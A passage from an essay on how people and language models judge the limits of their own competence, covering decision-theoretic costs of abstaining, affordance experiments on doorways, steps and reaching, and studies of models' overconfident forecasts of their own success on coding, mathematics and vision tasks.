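Abstaining is not always worthwhile, because ignorance near the boundary can be nearly harmless. Suppose an agent gains 1 if it attempts a task and succeeds, loses 9 if it attempts it and fails, and gets 0 if it declines. If its probability of success is p, the expected value of an attempt is p − 9(1 − p), or 10(p − 0.9), so it breaks even at p = 0.9. If that is also the competence threshold t, the expected loss from choosing wrongly is ten times the distance between p and t, which falls to zero at the boundary. Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025), in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, derive the general form of this result for any decision with two options and two outcomes.

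The table applies these stakes to the two models from the first table, on the tasks just either side of each model's boundary.

| Boundary | Digits | Success probability | Wrong choice | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual | 5 | 0.95 | Decline | 0.5 |
| Gradual | 6 | 0.88 | Attempt | 0.2 |
| Sharp | 7 | 0.99 | Decline | 0.9 |
| Sharp | 8 | 0.01 | Attempt | 8.9 |

If the model with the gradual boundary places that boundary one digit too high, it loses 0.2 on each six-digit problem. The model with the sharp boundary loses 8.9 on each eight-digit problem if it makes the same mistake, because a small error in the position of a sharp boundary produces a large error in the success probability.

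An agent whose estimates are always within 0.03 of the truth can lose at most 0.3 per task by following them, so it should not pay 0.5 to ask an expert. This is still true over thousands of similar tasks, because the fees add up along with the losses.

An agent's stated probability may not show which of these situations it is in. Suppose the agent says "90%" about a large set of tasks and is calibrated. If it has a 0.9 chance at each task, attempting and declining have the same expected value, and better self-knowledge would gain it nothing. If it always succeeds at nine-tenths of the tasks and never at the rest, attempting them all still has an expected value of 0, but an agent that could tell the two kinds apart would attempt only the ones it can do and gain 0.9 per task on average. With "99%", telling them apart would gain it only 0.09, and with "50%" it would gain 0.5. Perez-Lebel and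 colleagues prove more generally that differences in the chance of success among tasks with the same score can cause the greatest loss when that score is at the decision threshold.

They also tested six pretrained models on 14 hate-speech detection datasets. The usual measures of calibration error correlated very poorly with how much recalibrating a model improved its decisions. Fine-tuning, which can also separate cases that had received the same score, improved decisions more than recalibration did but required more computation.

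The loss from misjudging one's competence falls to zero at the boundary only if the competence threshold is the break-even point. Suppose a contract requires a success probability of 0.9 and imposes a fixed penalty of 100 for falsely claiming to meet the requirement. An agent with a success probability of 0.899 that makes the claim risks the same penalty as one with a probability of 0.2.

### Trying the task first

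An agent can try the task before anything depends on the result, instead of predicting whether it will succeed. If it always gives the same output for the same input, one trial shows whether it succeeds, however sharp or irregular the boundary between what it can and cannot do. A program can run the trial on an exact copy of itself, which leaves the original unchanged, whereas a practice jump can tire or train a climber. The copy needs the same input, tools and settings, but it has to skip the trial run, or each copy would start another without end.

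In the example of the calibrated "90%", a trial run is worth up to 0.9 per task if the agent always succeeds at some tasks and never at the others. If it has an independent 0.9 chance on every attempt, a trial run doesn't help it predict the next one, although it may be able to use the result of the trial itself. A single trial is also weak evidence of whether the agent's success probability meets the threshold. An agent with a success probability below 0.9 has less than a 5% chance of succeeding 29 times in a row, so such a streak is good evidence of ability. But an agent with a success probability of 0.95 has only about a 23% chance of achieving it. A margin for error is therefore still needed when outcomes are partly random, though more trials can narrow it.

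Someone also has to check the result. Casting out nines, an old digit-sum test of multiplication, accepts every correct product and roughly one in nine random wrong ones. A product that passes has a 90% chance of being correct if the agent's success probability is 0.5, but only a 69% chance if it is 0.2. Checking a legal opinion may take as much skill as writing one, and the agent may be no better at judging the result than it was at predicting whether it would succeed.

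When no check is available, the agent can at least compare its answers across several runs. Matta and colleagues had a Qwen language model answer 1,500 short factual questions 16 times each and used the share of matching answers as a measure of confidence. This measure had an AUROC of 0.825 for telling right answers from wrong ones, compared with 0.559 for the confidence that the model stated. But a model can repeat the same mistake 16 times, so agreement doesn't guarantee correctness. The share of matching answers also doesn't behave like a probability of being right. On 31% of two-step questions, the model's answers matched less often when it was given the answer to the first step and asked only the second than when it was asked the whole question, even though answering the whole question correctly requires getting the second step right.

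A trial run takes as long as the task, so one trial of an eight-hour job adds eight hours, and 29 trials add 232 hours unless they can run in parallel. Some attempts also can't be undone, such as deleting a database or performing surgery. A programmer can rehearse the deletion on a copy of the database, but how much she learns depends on how closely the copy matches the original. A climber facing a wide gap at a height can't safely test the crossing first, so she has to judge the distance by eye.

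## How people judge their own physical limits

Psychologists have measured how well people judge their own physical limits. In a typical experiment, someone looks at a step, doorway, slope or distant object, says whether she can manage it, and then tries. Researchers call a possibility for action an *affordance*, a term coined by the psychologist James Gibson. An affordance depends on the person as well as the place, since a child may fit through a gap too narrow for an adult.

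### Two curves for one person

Franchak and Adolph (2014), in *Affordances as Probabilistic Functions*, show how to measure a person's actual limit. They had a narrow-shouldered woman and a broad-shouldered man walk through doorways of various widths, then fitted an S-shaped curve to how often each passed without turning their shoulders. The curve's midpoint, the width at which the person succeeds half the time, was 46.6 cm for the woman and 55.2 cm for the man. Its spread, which measures how gradually the success rate changes with width, was 0.7 cm for her and 1.4 cm for him. If these spreads are standard deviations, as their unit suggests, her success probability rises from 0.1 to 0.9 over 1.8 cm and his over 3.6 cm.

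A second curve shows how often the person says "I can", or makes an attempt, at each width. The distance between the midpoints of the two curves is the person's bias, and the spread of the second curve shows how consistent her judgments are. In *Perception–action development from infants to adults*, Ishak, Franchak and Adolph (2014) fitted both curves for children and adults reaching through openings.

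The table combines the woman's measured curve with an invented curve for her judgments, which has a midpoint of 47.5 cm and a spread of 1 cm. The competence threshold is 0.9.

| Doorway (cm) | Success probability | Able? | Chance of saying "I can" | Chance of a wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 0.01 | No | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 46 | 0.20 | No | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 47 | 0.72 | No | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 48 | 0.98 | Yes | 0.69 | 0.31 |
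| 49 | 1.00 | Yes | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| 50 | 1.00 | Yes | 0.99 | 0.01 |

These judgments are unbiased for a threshold of 0.9, because her success probability reaches 0.9 at 47.5 cm. For a threshold of 0.5, they would be 0.9 cm too cautious. Experimenters seldom tell people which threshold to use, and people may have a different one in mind than the experimenter does. Franchak and Adolph describe a study of catching fly balls in which people's judgments matched the best they could do rather than what they managed half the time. They may have overestimated themselves, or they may have been judging whether they could ever catch such a ball.

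Measuring how a person's success rate changes with doorway width takes many trials near the width at which they succeed half the time. With two attempts at each width, the only possible success rates are 0, 50 and 100%. If the widths tested are 5 cm apart, a person's whole transition from failure to success could fall between two of them.

### Steps and doorways

William Warren's 1984 study of stair climbing started much of this research. He asked short and tall people whether they could climb steps of various heights, and found the height that each group judged climbable half the time. According to *The History and Philosophy of Ecological Psychology*, tall people accepted higher steps, but both groups put the limit at about 0.88 of their leg length. Warren also proposed that the highest climbable step equals leg length plus the length of the upper leg minus that of the lower leg. For someone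 whose legs measure 35 cm above the knee and 45 cm below it, this gives 70 cm, or 0.88 of leg length.

The agreement is striking, but Warren compared people's judgments with a model. *Perception of Affordance during Short-Term Exposure to Weightlessness in Parabolic Flight* explains that he computed their climbing ability from their body measurements. His result is therefore good evidence that judgments scale with the body, but much weaker evidence of how far any one person's judgment was from the highest step she could climb.

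Warren recalls in *Information Is Where You Find It* that he and Suzanne Whang asked large and small people whether they could walk straight through gaps of different widths. Large people required wider gaps, and the results were the same whether people stood still and used one eye or walked towards the gap with both eyes open. Franchak and Adolph add that people turn their shoulders at openings narrower than about 1.3 times their shoulder width, partly because the body sways in walking. People's judgments follow the width they need more closely than they follow shoulder width, so they seem to allow for the sway. Most of the virtual-reality studies reviewed in *Tracing affordances* (2025) build on Warren and Whang's experiment.

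### Errors and hesitation near the limit

The margin-for-error argument predicts that people's judgments of their own ability become unreliable near its limit. A peak of errors there supports the argument only weakly, because anyone whose answers change gradually from "I cannot" to "I can" near her real limit will make most of her errors there, as in the table. The width of the band of errors, and whether errors disappear outside it, are more informative.

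Randerath and Frey (2016), in *Diagnostics and Training of Affordance Perception in Healthy Young Adults*, used two tasks to test how accurately people judge their physical limits. In one, 27 people judged whether their hand would fit through openings up to 1.6 cm wider or narrower than the smallest it could fit through. In the other, 19 seated people judged whether they could reach objects up to 16 cm nearer or farther than their maximum reach. In both tasks, errors were most common and answers slowest close to the limit. For the hand, this error-prone band was narrow, with accuracy reaching 100% somewhere between 0.8 and 1.6 cm from the limit, or 8 to 16% of the average hand's width.

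In the reaching task, people overestimated their reach and were least accurate for objects 2 or 4 cm too far away. Moving the midpoint of the woman's judgments in the table down to 46 cm would produce a similar bias. She would then be wrong 84% of the time at 47 cm but only 2% at 48 cm.

People do not always overestimate their limits, however. In the hand task they leaned slightly towards "no". In *Effects of response task on reaction time and the detection of affordances*, Pepping and Li asked whether the errors in such studies come from how researchers measure judgments. Their participants accurately perceived how high they could reach, both standing and jumping.

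Response times fit the prediction less well than errors do. Plumert (1995), in *Relations Between Children's Overestimation of Their Physical Abilities and Accident Proneness*, tested 20 college students and 40 children on reaching up, reaching forward, stepping across a gap and ducking under a bar. She set each task 13% below the person's measured maximum, at the maximum, or 8% or 13% above it. The adults were accurate except at 8% above. Across all ages, people decided fastest at 13% below, slower at the maximum and slowest at 8% above, but they were not significantly faster at 13% above than at 8% above. Perhaps 13% was not far enough beyond the limit for people to feel sure.

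People can also come to hesitate less without becoming more accurate, so a quick answer near the limit isn't necessarily reliable. When Randerath and Frey's participants judged the openings again in a second session, those who had received no feedback answered faster than before, especially near the limit, but no more accurately. They had probably settled on a rule, whether or not it was a good one.

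Infants too young to say what they can do also hesitate near the limit of their ability. Plumert describes an earlier experiment in which 14-month-olds paused longest before going down 20° slopes, which about half walked down and half slid down. Nearly all walked down 10° slopes and slid down 30° slopes.

In all these tasks, people can see the quantity that matters, such as a width or a height, but they can't see friction when judging whether a floor is too slippery to walk on. *Why walkers slip*, by Joh, Adolph and colleagues, reports a survey in which 91% of people said they would look for shine, which proved to be an unreliable cue. Someone who relies on shine may be confident about a dull floor that is far too slippery for her. Leaving a margin for error by avoiding even slightly shiny floors would not protect her, because she can misjudge floors that are far beyond her limit.

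Where errors do cluster near the boundary, their frequency can show where reliability drops but not where knowledge ends. Suppose someone says "I can" in one of every ten trials with an opening slightly too small for her hand. Whether she *knows* that her hand will go through an opening that just fits depends on how many errors in nearby cases are compatible with knowledge. Williamson and Pritchard disagree about this, and more trials would not settle it, because the experiments record only whether an answer was right and how long it took.

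### What practice and feedback change

In Randerath and Frey's second session, half of the people in the reaching task first judged and then tried 36 reaches. Their accuracy in later judgments rose from 75% to 85%. The others judged the same 36 distances without trying to reach them, and their accuracy rose from 74% to 78%, which was not a statistically significant change. The difference in improvement between the groups was not significant either, so the evidence for feedback is weaker than it appears from these figures.

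The hand task gives stronger evidence, because only the people who tried the openings became more accurate, and the improvement carried over to the hand they hadn't tried. In both tasks, feedback made people better at telling possible tasks from impossible ones, on a measure that does not depend on how readily a person says "yes". In the reaching task, the group's bias towards "yes" also shrank, though this was only a trend. Improvement was most obvious close to the limit, so feedback seems to narrow the band, but it did not remove it.

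People did not need an accurate picture of their own bodies to benefit. Most people in the reaching task overestimated their arm length, by 4.8 cm on average, and the estimates varied widely. Yet these errors did not correlate with how accurately they judged their reach. In the hand task, where there is less movement to take into account, people's accuracy did correlate with how well they judged the size of their hand.

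As Plumert points out, a single success or failure does not tell a child how much more or less she could have done. In Plumert's second experiment, 48 children had four practice trials, either all 10% below their maximum or all 10% above it. The 8-year-olds then judged tasks 13% beyond their ability more accurately than tasks 8% beyond it, which the 8-year-olds in the first experiment, who had no practice, had not done. This suggests that practice helped, but it is not conclusive because the two groups were in different experiments. Practice had much the same effect whether the children succeeded or failed at it. The 6-year-olds still overestimated themselves at both distances.

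Practice at an action can move the limit. Franchak and Adolph combined data on 178 infants aged 10 to 18 months walking down slopes. Infants who had been walking for longer could manage steeper slopes, and walking experience explained 60% of the variation in their limits. It explained almost none of the variation in how gradually their success rate fell as slopes got steeper. Because the limit rises with experience, even an infant who had learned hers exactly would soon have to relearn it.

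### Leaving room when failure costs more

People may also stay clear of a limit because they want to avoid the consequences of exceeding it. A 50% chance of success may be worth taking at a doorway, where failure only means getting stuck, but not on a ledge, where failure means a fall. Franchak and Adolph report that 17-month-old infants, college students and people over 65 all made more cautious decisions on ledges than at doorways. In another study they cite, people said they would leave more room when ducking under a metal barrier than under a foam one.

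Rewards can make people bolder. In an earlier study by Ishak, Adolph and Lin, participants could win candy by reaching through an opening, and they tried openings about 1 cm too small for their hands. Randerath and Frey compare them with their own participants, who were slightly cautious. The two studies differed in other ways, including the shape of the opening, but the boldness would be explained by the small prize and the fact that failing was harmless. People may therefore be willing to try something without believing they can do it.

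An experimenter can separate people's choices from their self-knowledge by setting the stakes and measuring how much their movements vary. Trommershäuser, Maloney and Landy (2003) did this with rapid pointing. *Testing Whether Humans Have an Accurate Model of Their Own Motor Uncertainty* (2013) describes the task as reaching quickly towards a touch screen showing two partly overlapping circles, with a reward for hitting the green one and a penalty for hitting the red one. Because fast movements vary, someone who aims at the middle of the green circle will sometimes hit the red one, so aiming farther from the red circle can be better.

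The best aim point is the one with the highest expected gain, and it depends on how much the person's own movements scatter. *Optimizing motor decision-making through competition with opponents* (2020) gives the standard formula for expected gain, EG(E) = ∫ G(e) P(e|E) de, where E is the aim point, e is where the movement ends, G(e) is the gain for ending there, and P(e|E) is the probability density of ending there when aiming at E.

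Suppose someone slides a pen towards a line 30 cm away and earns one point for each centimetre, but nothing if she crosses the line. If she aimed at the line, she would cross it half the time. She should aim 2.2 cm short of it if her movements scatter around the aim point with a standard deviation of 1 cm, and 3.8 cm short if the standard deviation is 2 cm.

People in the pointing experiments came close to the best aim point. *Aberrant decision-making as a risk factor for falls in aging* (2024) concludes that people accurately take into account their own variability and the costs. Franchak and Adolph add that people adapt even when experimenters artificially make their movements more variable. This is the best evidence that people can choose a suitable margin without working it out. But *Testing Whether Humans Have an Accurate Model of Their Own Motor Uncertainty* cautions that such studies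 are not very sensitive tests of what people know about their own errors. The expected gain changes little near the best aim point, so someone who somewhat misjudges her scatter may still earn close to the maximum.

Other experiments found that people kept making poor choices. *Motor planning under temporal uncertainty is suboptimal* (2015) reports such choices in timing tasks where an error in one direction is worse than an error in the other, just as taking off too late is worse for a ski jumper than taking off slightly too early. In *Sub-optimality in motor planning is retained throughout 9 days practice* (2016), the problem persisted over 2,250 trials, and some people kept aiming too close to the riskiest moment. *Sub-optimality in motor planning is not improved by explicit observation* (2019) found that showing people the scatter of their own movements did not help either.

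That last result suggests that people may know roughly how much their movements vary and still take too much risk. Nagengast, Braun and Wolpert (2011), in *Risk-sensitivity and the mean-variance trade-off*, tested whether attitudes to risk affect movement by offering people a choice between a fixed amount of effort and one that could turn out higher or lower. If attitudes to risk do affect movement, two people who know their own abilities equally well can leave different margins, so the size of a margin alone does not show how well someone knows their limits.

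### Children who overestimate themselves

In Plumert's first experiment, both 6- and 8-year-olds were nearly always right about tasks within their ability, but they said they could do about half of the tasks that were beyond it. Their accuracy on the easier tasks means little by itself, because a child who said "yes" to everything would be right about all of them. The children weren't simply doing that, since they said "no" to the other half of the impossible tasks.

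Performance near the limit was also inconsistent. In that experiment, participants failed about 29% of the tasks set at their measured maximum and succeeded at about one in seven of those set 8% above it. Plumert excluded these tasks from the accuracy scores. The scores therefore compare each judgment with the result of one attempt, not with the probability of success.

The children were playing a game in which a success earned a point, a failure lost one and saying "no" left the score unchanged. At 8% above the maximum, about six in seven attempts failed, so saying "yes" lost an average of 0.7 points. But Plumert notes that the children also wanted to try the activities and that failing could not hurt them. Their answers may partly reflect eagerness, and young children have trouble separating what they want to do from what they can do.

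Ishak and colleagues found a similar pattern without asking for verbal answers. Children aged 16 months to 5 years were more likely than older participants to try to reach through openings that were too small. They were also more likely to touch an opening before refusing it, which is an easy way to test it when failure is harmless.

Overestimating one's physical abilities may be linked to accidents outside the laboratory. Plumert asked parents how many accidents requiring medical attention their children had had. The 6-year-olds who judged impossible tasks less accurately tended to have had more accidents (the correlation between accuracy and accidents was −0.44 in the first experiment and −0.48 in the second). The 8-year-olds showed no such relationship. The groups of 6-year-olds had only 20 and 24 children, and something else, such as impulsiveness, might explain both the errors and the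 accidents. Other researchers found no correlation between infants' falls at home and their avoidance of steep slopes, though Plumert suggests that infants may differ too little in their serious falls for a correlation to show.

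## Language models predicting success before they try

Like the children in Plumert's experiments, most language models overestimate their chances when researchers ask how likely they are to succeed at a task. Models can learn to forecast their own success, but those in the experiments described here had no such training.

Many recent models write out hidden reasoning before they reply, which makes it harder to test whether they can predict their own success. A model asked whether it could solve a short problem may solve it in that reasoning and base its forecast on the result. Experimenters avoid this by turning the reasoning off or by choosing tasks too long to finish in it.

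### A misplaced boundary and a blurred one

A self-model can put the boundary in the wrong place, or it can fail to distinguish between tasks near the boundary. The table shows both faults, using two invented self-models for the multiplying model with the gradual boundary. The competence threshold is 0.7, so the multiplying model counts as able to multiply numbers of up to seven digits.

| Digits in each number | Success probability | Overconfident estimate | Blurred estimate |
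|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| 6 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 7 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| 9 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.12 |

The overconfident self-model places the boundary one digit too high, so it wrongly predicts success at eight digits. The blurred self-model doesn't distinguish six digits from nine, and it wrongly predicts failure at six and seven.

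Researchers usually measure overconfidence as the average forecast minus the actual success rate. If all seven lengths are equally common, the overconfident self-model forecasts 76% on average when the success rate is 63%. The blurred one forecasts 64%, so it is nearly perfect by this measure. But the overconfident self-model ranks the tasks correctly, and its AUROC of 0.88 is as high as the true probabilities would achieve, compared with 0.79 for the blurred one.

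Anyone who knows about the overconfidence can make every verdict right by raising the required estimate from 0.7 to 0.8. Changing the threshold doesn't help with the blurred self-model, because its estimates for seven and eight digits are the same. The margin-for-error argument predicts blurring near the boundary, but not that agents will overrate themselves.

The AUROC for a whole set of tasks is a poor test for blurring, because it depends on which tasks are included. With only four- and ten-digit problems, both self-models would score 0.93. With only seven- and eight-digit problems, the blurred one would score 0.5, but even the true probabilities would score only 0.62, because success at those lengths depends partly on chance. A low AUROC near the boundary therefore doesn't prove that the self-model is inaccurate. To find out, an experimenter has to estimate the success probability from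 repeated attempts at similar tasks, as Franchak and Adolph did with doorways.

### Coding tasks and paid contracts

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) reports three experiments with models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families. The first used BigCodeBench, a test of 1,140 Python programming tasks. The experimenters asked each model for its percentage chance of solving a task in a single attempt, and warned it that a later failure would be a very costly mistake. They turned hidden reasoning off and asked for the solution separately.

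Every model overestimated its success rate, but most ranked the tasks better than chance, generally giving higher forecasts to those they went on to solve. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this. The Claude models were an exception. The more capable ones were less overconfident and seemed better at distinguishing tasks they would solve from tasks they would fail, although most of them still did this less well than several Llama and GPT models.

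In the second experiment, each model acted as a contractor and received nine offers in a row. Each offer was for a BigCodeBench task, and it paid $1 for a correct solution and cost $1 for a wrong one. For each offer, the model stated its chance of success and accepted or declined. It could see its earlier offers, decisions and results. The experimenters ran 512 such sequences, one for each possible order of solvable and unsolvable tasks. Half of all the tasks were therefore solvable, so a model that accepted every offer would break even, as would one that declined every offer. A model that accepted only the tasks it could solve would earn an average of 50 cents per offer.

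Some models learned to choose better. By the fifth offer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half of the contracts, which is the ideal rate, and its profits rose. GPT 4.1 hardly changed its forecasts or decisions and roughly broke even. All the models remained overconfident. After eight offers, on average half of which were for tasks they could not do, they still forecast success more than half the time.

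The models that earned more had mostly begun declining more contracts, without getting much better at telling solvable tasks from unsolvable ones. This works only if their forecasts already contain some information. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model accepts 99% of the solvable contracts and 90% of the unsolvable ones, and earns 4.5 cents per offer. If it requires a higher predicted chance of success, so that it accepts 69% and 31% instead, it earns 19 cents per offer, even though it ranks the tasks no better than before. Declining contracts at random would not have increased its earnings.

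Barkan and colleagues also examined whether the models' decisions matched their forecasts. Each model largely behaved as if it accepted contracts when its stated probability of success was above a certain cut-off and declined them when it was below. The researchers used this cut-off to work out how heavily the model weighted losses relative to gains. For example, if a model with no profit so far has a cut-off of 75%, it must weight a one-dollar loss three times as heavily as a one-dollar gain, because 0.75 × 1 = 0.25 × 3. By this measure, all the models were risk-averse, and their decisions were roughly rational given their inflated forecasts.

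Overconfident forecasts could also explain the high cut-offs, because even a risk-neutral model should wait for a forecast of 75% if its forecasts of 75% come true only half the time. The stated probabilities may thus be more inflated than whatever guides the decisions. The prompt may also have raised the cut-offs, since it described past failures as a sign of overconfidence and instructed the models to be more judicious.

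The contracts provide little evidence about judgment near the limit of a model's ability, because of how Barkan and colleagues chose the tasks. They used 271 tasks that all the original models had solved and 193 that all of them had failed, and left out the other 676, which some models had solved and others had failed. They adjusted the set slightly for two models released later. The omitted tasks are more likely to be close to the limit of any one model's ability. A model could also predict its results on the remaining tasks well from what is hard for language models in general, without any information about its own abilities.

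The third experiment followed ten models through longer jobs, in which they had to fix faults in existing software using up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command. After each call, the model estimated its chance of eventually succeeding. Only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident as it worked, while the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident. The Sonnet models quickly gained confidence on jobs they went on to complete, which at first improved their discrimination. But their confidence also rose gradually on jobs they would fail, and by the later steps they discriminated less well than at the start. Models with hidden reasoning did no better than those without it.

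The newest models in these experiments, GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, already have successors, but more recent work on other models also finds overconfidence. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models forecast their success on command-line tasks before taking any action. The average forecast exceeded the success rate by 13 percentage points for GLM-5.2, the best of the models, and by 38 for the small Qwen3.5-9B. All the models lowered their forecasts on a harder set of tasks, but their success rates fell further, and the gaps grew by two or three points. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), the confidence that agents stated early in long tasks only weakly predicted failure. Even at the end, average confidence was 65%, and forecasts typically missed the success rate by 34 points.

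### A hundred open conjectures

For *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra in August 2026 to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, which uses differential equations to study curved shapes. Half were to be little known and half moderately well known. The model had to include only conjectures it thought it had at least a 50% chance of proving or disproving, and it gave its probability of success for each. Instances of the model then worked on all 100 until 1 September, with access to the literature and computing tools.

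Thirteen of the problems were excluded. Eight had already been solved when the model made its forecasts, although its list correctly described only three of them as solved. Three others were not clear true-or-false questions. For the last two, the model's answers exploited conditions missing from the wording and did not settle what mathematicians had meant to ask. The model's forecasts for the remaining 87 conjectures averaged 0.617, which implies about 54 successes, but it resolved nine.

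| Forecast | Conjectures | Average forecast | Share resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 0.048 |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 0.053 |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 0.176 |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 0.375 |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0.900 | 0.000 |

All nine successes have proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify each step, though some of the proofs assume geometric facts that Lean's library does not yet cover. Many of the failures occurred because the model mistook a plausible simplification of the problem for a route to a full proof. The conjecture it gave a 90% chance reduced to a set of inequalities that it could not prove.

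The forecasts contained some information about which conjectures the model would resolve, with an AUROC of 0.714. The 17 conjectures with forecasts of at least 0.75 yielded four of the nine successes, a rate of 24%, compared with 7% for the rest. But nine successes are very few, and they are not independent. Two came from one argument about magnetic fields and three from another shared method, leaving six separate breakthroughs. When Khaitan and colleagues allowed for groups of related problems, using a slightly larger set of 92, the 95% interval for the AUROC ran from 0.41 to 0.91, which includes the chance level of 0.5.

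The study also did not set how much time or computation the model could use on each conjecture. If its instances used more on the conjectures with high forecasts, that alone could explain part of the ranking.

In the four bands with more than one conjecture, the forecasts were too high by a similar amount, between 0.45 and 0.57. This looks as if the model misplaced the limit of its ability, but it also chose the problems itself, and selection can make a model that is only imprecise about its ability look overconfident. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of resolving each of 100 conjectures and no chance of resolving another 900. It gives a 60% forecast to 50 of the 100 and to 50 of the hopeless ones, and 0% to the rest. Across all 1,000, it forecasts 60 successes, which is exactly right on average. If it lists only the 100 conjectures it rated at 60%, it still forecasts 60 successes but will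 get about 30, so it looks badly overconfident even though its only error was to confuse some conjectures with others.

The real model's forecasts were far too high for the conjectures it listed. The conjectures it rated below 0.5 are missing, so nobody can tell whether it overrates itself in general or picked out the problems it had misjudged most. The study also provides very little evidence about the region around a competence threshold of 0.5, because the model resolved fewer than two-fifths of the conjectures in every band.

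### Ratings of difficulty

Other researchers have asked for difficulty ratings instead of probabilities. In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) gave 38 models 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems. Each model rated each problem's difficulty from 1 to 10 without solving it and, in separate calls, attempted the plain version ten times, five of them with a request for an explanation. The table groups the model-problem pairs by the model's difficulty rating.

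| Model's rating of the problem | Correct answers | Pairs with no correct answer in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0–4.0 | 66.6% | 14.2% |
| 4.2–6.5 | 67.7% | 12.8% |
| 6.6–7.5 | 59.4% | 20.4% |
| 7.6–9.5 | 38.1% | 42.3% |

The models could pick out the hardest problems, but accuracy did not differ between the two easiest groups, and the overall correlation between rating and accuracy was only −0.185. If the models judged poorly only near the limit of their ability, the ratings would instead separate problems well at both ends and poorly in the middle. The correlation may be weak partly because the models were pooled, since a 7 from one model may mean the same as a 5 from another.

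Akimitsu also added an irrelevant passage to each problem, which lowered accuracy by 12 percentage points. The models rated these versions slightly easier, by 0.18 points on average, although this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07). If they had a sense of what they could do, they should have rated them harder. Accuracy fell most on the problems that the models had rated easiest, so a user who gave a model only problems it rated easy would have had no protection against this kind of failure.

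Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) report an even weaker connection in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*. They had 21 models estimate the difficulty of questions from medical, English and college admission exams, and compared the estimates with each model's own mistakes. The AUROC averaged 0.56, and the best model, GPT-5, reached 0.67. The models were judging how hard the questions would be for students and had the correct answers in front of them, so the paper goes too far in concluding that they cannot predict their own limitations. A model may correctly rate a medical question as hard for students and still find it easy. The result does show that a general sense of difficulty cannot take the place of a self-model.

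*The Self-Execution Benchmark* (Ezra, Weizman and Azaria, 2025) tested whether models could predict which exam questions they would find harder, by having them rank sets of four from easiest to hardest. The larger models ordered around 70% of pairs correctly and the smaller ones around 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. Models with hidden reasoning did no better than comparable models without it. A question counted as harder if the model got it wrong or, when both answers in a pair were right or both were wrong, if it needed a longer answer. Since the larger models answered more than four-fifths of the questions correctly, most pairs consisted of two correct answers, so the test mainly measured whether a model could predict how much it would write.

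### Strengths, weaknesses and a scale of difficulty

An agent can also be right about its average performance but wrong about its strengths and weaknesses. In *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, Kim and Moon (2026) tested this on models that answer questions about images. For each of 11 kinds of task, such as counting objects or reading charts, they described the task to the model, showed it two examples, and asked how many of 100 new questions it would get right. They then compared the model's predictions with its actual accuracy.

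The 26 freely downloadable models in this comparison predicted an average accuracy of 84% and achieved 72%. Some of the strongest commercial models predicted too low, Gemini 3.8 Flash by 12 points and Claude Sonnet 5.5 by 18. GPT-6.1 Terra predicted 86% on average and achieved 87%, but it predicted its lowest accuracy for finding small details in large images, where it was right 94% of the time.

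When Kim and Moon compared kinds of task two at a time, the downloadable models' forecasts identified the harder one in only 52% of cases, or 58 to 68% with other example questions. The average accuracy of the *other* models identified it in 94%, because what is hard for one model is mostly hard for all of them. Other models' results are therefore a much better guide to where a model will struggle than its own forecasts. The forecasts were also of little use for predicting how a model differed from the others. After Kim and Moon removed the effect of shared difficulty, the correlation between forecast and accuracy averaged 0.12, with an interval that included zero.

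With no record of past results, the models' forecasts of their own success were off by 22 percentage points on average. After the models saw 15 earlier questions of the same kind, with their own answers marked right or wrong, the error fell to 12 points. When the answers were not marked, it fell only to 19. Repeating the success rate in the marked record would still have been more accurate than the models' forecasts. For a model that is right 72% of the time, the success rate over 15 questions differs from 72% by about 9 points on average, by chance alone. The weaker models mostly predicted a higher success rate than their record supported, so they did not make full use of the evidence.

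Some information about a model's particular weaknesses becomes available once it starts answering. Kim and Moon had each model answer five questions of each kind without telling it whether it was right, and recorded the probability its computation gave each answer. These probabilities tracked the model's particular strengths and weaknesses more closely than its forecasts did, with a correlation of 0.26 compared with 0.12. The confidence models stated in words after answering was much less informative.

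One part of the study resembles the series of ever harder tasks in the margin-for-error argument. Kim and Moon varied the number of objects in counting questions, from one to three up to more than 20, and asked models to forecast their accuracy at each level. All 27 downloadable models underestimated how much their accuracy would fall. For 22 of them, the forecast for 21 to 50 objects was within five points of the forecast for one to three. The forecasts of these 22 models barely reflected any limit to their ability, so their misjudgments were not confined to tasks near that limit.

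## Trained self-assessment and where its errors fall

Language models that haven't been trained to judge their own ability are mostly overconfident when asked to forecast their success. Developers can train a model to make this judgment, or look for signs of success or failure in its internal computation before it answers. Either method might narrow the borderline band, but the remaining errors may not lie close to the capability boundary. Learning theory predicts errors near the boundary only under extra assumptions, such as a single scale of difficulty.

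### Training a model to delegate

Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, trained six small models from the Qwen3 and OLMo2 families to decide, before starting a problem, whether to attempt it themselves ("self-solve") or pass it to a stronger system ("delegate"). To find the right choice for each problem, they had each model attempt it five times before training. A mathematics problem counted as solvable if at least one answer was right. A multiple-choice science question needed at least three right answers, because one of ten options is easier to guess than an exact number.

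The rule for mathematics sets a low competence threshold. A model with only about a 0.13 chance of solving a problem on each attempt is as likely as not to succeed at least once in five independent attempts. The models had to learn a boundary at that level, so "self-solve" is a much weaker claim than "I can do this reliably".

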